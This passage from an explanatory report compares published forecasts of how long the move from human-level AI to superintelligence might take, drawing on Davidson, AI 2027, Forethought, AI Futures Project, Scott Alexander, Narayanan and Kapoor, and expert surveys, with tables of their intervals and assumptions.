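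These intervals are long partly because hardware improves more slowly than the other sources of AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* puts the gain in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Closing a 10,000-fold gap at that rate alone would take about 23 years. Labs have moved much faster by spending more and finding better methods, and a forecast based on hardware prices leaves out both.

Moravec's first date was far too early. Kurzweil's 2029 date now falls within the range that many forecasters consider likely. His 2045 date is still open, but a 16-year interval looks long unless growth in compute slows sharply soon after 2029.

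At the other extreme, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated a transition of days or weeks as plausible. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave a range from years down to seconds. The shortest of these times are hard to defend with today's methods, because a better model usually requires a training run of weeks or months. They would become plausible again if an AI could improve itself greatly without new training.

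Tom Davidson's 2023 model was the first to calculate in detail how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson divided research on software and chips into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20 percent of them to all of them. His best guess was that this would take about three years. That estimate covers the period before human-level AI, and AI Futures Project notes that Davidson never claimed the model could describe the period after it well.

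With Davidson's original settings, the model put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and methods have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original forecast therefore put the start of the transition too late. It is still unclear whether the three-year estimate for the transition was right, because people disagree about when AI passed 20 percent.

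### One year in AI 2027

The best-known short forecast is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027. It puts the median time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence at about one year, assuming training compute does not grow. A superhuman coder can do the coding work of a lab's best engineer 30 times faster, and the lab can afford to run 30 copies for every human researcher.

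They split the interval into three steps. For each, they estimated how long people would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. The last column below assumes that the speed-up rises by a steady percentage during each step.

| Step | Research time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 rising to 25 | 5 months |
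| To an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 25 rising to 250 | 4 months |
| To superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 rising to 2,000 | 2 months |

So the forecast compresses 118 years of human research into about a year. The interval is that short only because the speed-up keeps growing. It would be about five years if the speed-up rose to 25 times and stayed there, and 24 years if it stayed at 5 times.

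The evidence for these speed-ups is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland broke down the ways a superhuman coder could help, but for the later milestones they relied heavily on asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations. We can't use the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 to test a 25-fold or 250-fold speed-up, because it comes from much weaker AI that still works alongside people.

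The one year that people remember from Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is the middle of a very wide distribution. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which is between three months and more than 70 years later.

### How much progress could fit into a year

In a Forethought study from August 2025, Davidson and Houlden simulated how many years of ordinary AI progress might happen in a single year after AI had automated AI research, rather than forecasting a date for superintelligence. The simulation starts when a lab can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

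The result depends on three quantities. The first is the initial speed-up in software progress, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is the returns to research, r, which range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is the ceiling on software efficiency, and every simulated explosion fades as software approaches it.

In about 60 percent of the simulations, at least three years of progress fit into one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. Forethought assumes that effective compute has grown tenfold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap equals four years of progress. The chance of closing that gap within a year is therefore between 20 and 60 percent.

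The initial speed-up may matter more than whether progress then accelerates. With no new chips, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take 8.4 years at the old rate of efficiency growth. It would take about four years if the pace doubled and stayed there, about a year if it rose eightfold, and about three months if it rose 32-fold. A forecaster could therefore expect superintelligence a year after AI automates AI research without expecting any acceleration after the initial speed-up.

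One source for this initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, who estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. They gave higher numbers when asked about separate causes, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments. People who think experiment compute is the main constraint would choose a value near the bottom of the range.

Two of the other assumptions have opposite effects. Labs would probably keep adding chips, which would speed up progress, but they might also pause to study what their AI had built, or regulators might make them pause. Forethought has little faith in the exact numbers but thinks progress could easily be three times as fast over a year, and won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in methods.

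### Why AI Futures Project now expects a longer interval

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had replaced its AI 2027 forecast with a fuller model. In 26 percent of simulations in Lifland's version, superintelligence came within one year of AI becoming able to do all of a lab's coding, and in 43 percent it came within three years. Lifland then raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because labs could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

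Once coding is fully automated, the most important skill in this model is "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right lessons from them. Faster coding soon stops helping because compute for experiments runs short, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. How quickly AI improves from there depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

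In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last if better taste is the only thing that helps. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take just over three months under the old assumption and 26 months under the new one.

In the median case, therefore, better taste alone does not cause runaway progress, although taste-driven doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Superintelligence can still arrive within a few years because the lab in the model can keep adding chips. This also makes extremely long intervals less likely than in AI 2027, which had no extra compute to sustain progress if the loop faded.

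Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. AI Futures Project based the new estimate on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures, which may or may not be a good guide. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that this rate of improvement was the most important number for a fast explosion and that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. The tests of research judgment that have appeared since are too small and noisy to determine the rate.

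In the same interview, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years from full coding automation to superintelligence, with about a 20 percent chance that it would take more than ten. AI would match the top experts partway through that period, so the time from then to superintelligence would be shorter.

Subtracting one median date from another would give a different answer. Lifland's median was 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the interval was only 1.25 years. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

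| | Automated coding | Top-expert AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2029 | 2039 | 10 years |
| Future B | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 2037 | 1 year |

The median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence are five years apart, although the interval is one year in two of the three futures. Many published forecasts give only dates, so readers who subtract one from the other can easily get an interval that the forecaster doesn't believe.

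AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons. The expected time after automated coding changed much less, with only a small adjustment that made Kokotajlo's forecast slightly faster.

The forecast arrival dates are also sensitive to modeling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, a single setting in the AI Futures Model, could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

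The model links early arrival of human-level AI to a fast transition to superintelligence, because AI that learns research skills quickly does so both before and after reaching human level. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. If human-level AI takes until the 2040s, labs will have far more chips by then, so the first system to reach it could improve very quickly. Both effects seem real, and the evidence doesn't show which is larger.

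### The case for a slower transition

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, expects a somewhat longer interval. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he estimates the time from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year, a 50 percent chance of less than four years, and a 75 percent chance of less than ten.

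His main argument is that the step from expert to beyond genius is smaller than the step from below a child's level to an expert's, which AI made in a few years in many fields. Chess and Go followed this pattern, though at different speeds. A chess program first beat a leading grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, the same step took less than two years. Both games have clear rules and an automatic score, which most professions lack.

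Alexander also gives reasons why the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be slow. A lack of training data or compute could start to slow progress only after AI reaches human level. An AI might also beat experts thanks to a few extraordinary strengths while still making foolish mistakes, and genius may require fixing all of them.

He separately forecasts when an AI could produce a century's worth of technology in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. His median is ten years after human-level AI, six years later than his median for the lower endpoint, because new technology takes tinkering as well as intelligence.

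*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives no interval because they doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept. *From AGI to ASI* summarizes their view as one in which AI matters about as much as the internet and spreads slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, since companies have to reorganize their work and learn from experience. They also think that few real tasks leave AI as much room to outperform humans as chess does. For example, chance may limit how well anyone, human or AI, can forecast world events.

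The headroom argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will be far ahead of humans at everything, but mathematics has turned out to have a lot of headroom. The slow adoption argument concerns a different interval, the time between building an AI and its widespread use. A lab could have a superintelligence while most offices are still learning to use its predecessor. Alexander thinks this order is likely, since his median estimate is four years for superhuman AI and ten years for AI to spread through half of knowledge work.

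| Forecast | From | To | Interval | Feedback from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 (historical) | Human-level AI, 2040 | Far beyond people, 2050 | 10 years | Not modeled, hardware trend |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 (historical) | Human-level AI, 2029 | Singularity, 2045 | 16 years | Part of a steady trend in computing |
| Davidson, 2023 (historical) | 20% of tasks automated | 100% of tasks | About 3 years | AI speeds up software and chip research |
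| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | Very strong, no added training compute |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | None | None | Decades for economic effects | Weak, real-world experience sets the pace |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI research automated | No fixed endpoint | 60% chance of 3 years' progress in 1 | Strong at first, then fades, fixed chips |
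| Lifland for AI Futures Project, December 2025 | All coding automated | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Through research taste, chips still growing |
| Astral Codex Ten, undated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Beyond genius in 90% of fields | Median 4 years | Uncertain, could fizzle or soar |

The recent medians cluster between one and four years, but the forecasts agree less than this suggests. Alexander mostly defers to AI Futures Project on timelines, and Forethought and AI Futures Project draw on each other's work. The range of uncertainty within each forecast is also much wider than the differences between the medians.

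### What surveys of researchers found

AI researchers as a group have expected a slower transition than these forecasters. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the survey went online again as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Respondents assumed that machines would at some point reach human level, then gave the probability that machine intelligence would "greatly surpass[] the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years and within 30 years after that.

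*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put a similar question to machine learning researchers. It asked how likely AI was to perform vastly better than people in all tasks two years after reaching human level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers from that survey and two later ones:

| Survey | Median probability within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
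| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 10% | 75% |
| AI researchers, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore expected the transition to take more than two years but probably less than thirty. In the oldest survey, the most cited AI researchers were more doubtful, giving median probabilities of 5 percent for a transition within two years and 50 percent for one within thirty. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15 and 90 percent.

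The later surveys define human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines should need little further improvement to become superintelligent, so an answer of 10 percent is more skeptical than it first appears.

The researchers' other answers fit poorly with this skepticism. Since 2016, a majority have thought it at least about as likely as not that a feedback loop would make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress in technology within two years of human-level AI, twice the median chance given to AI vastly better than people. Respondents may have thought that huge numbers of human-level AIs would be enough to cause an explosion in technology, or they may not have thought about the question for long.

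These surveys are also old. The last one dates from 2023, before reasoning models and coding agents, and the median answer about a two-year transition hadn't changed in a decade. Newer surveys have mostly covered when human-level AI will arrive. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050. The published highlights give no estimate of how long superintelligence would take after that.

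METR (2025) came closer to the question of speed in a small pilot with the same institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration. This meant effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years before 2024.

The experts' median forecast was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training. If AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians would be 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. The experts thought an acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human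 researchers, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

With only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, the percentages are little more than a record of what these people thought in 2025. The threshold of three times the earlier pace is still useful for comparison. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gap would take about 14 months to close. By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier pace over the past year, which would close the same gap in almost two years. For the forecast to come true, progress would have to average three times the earlier pace from about now, because any two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 1, 2027.
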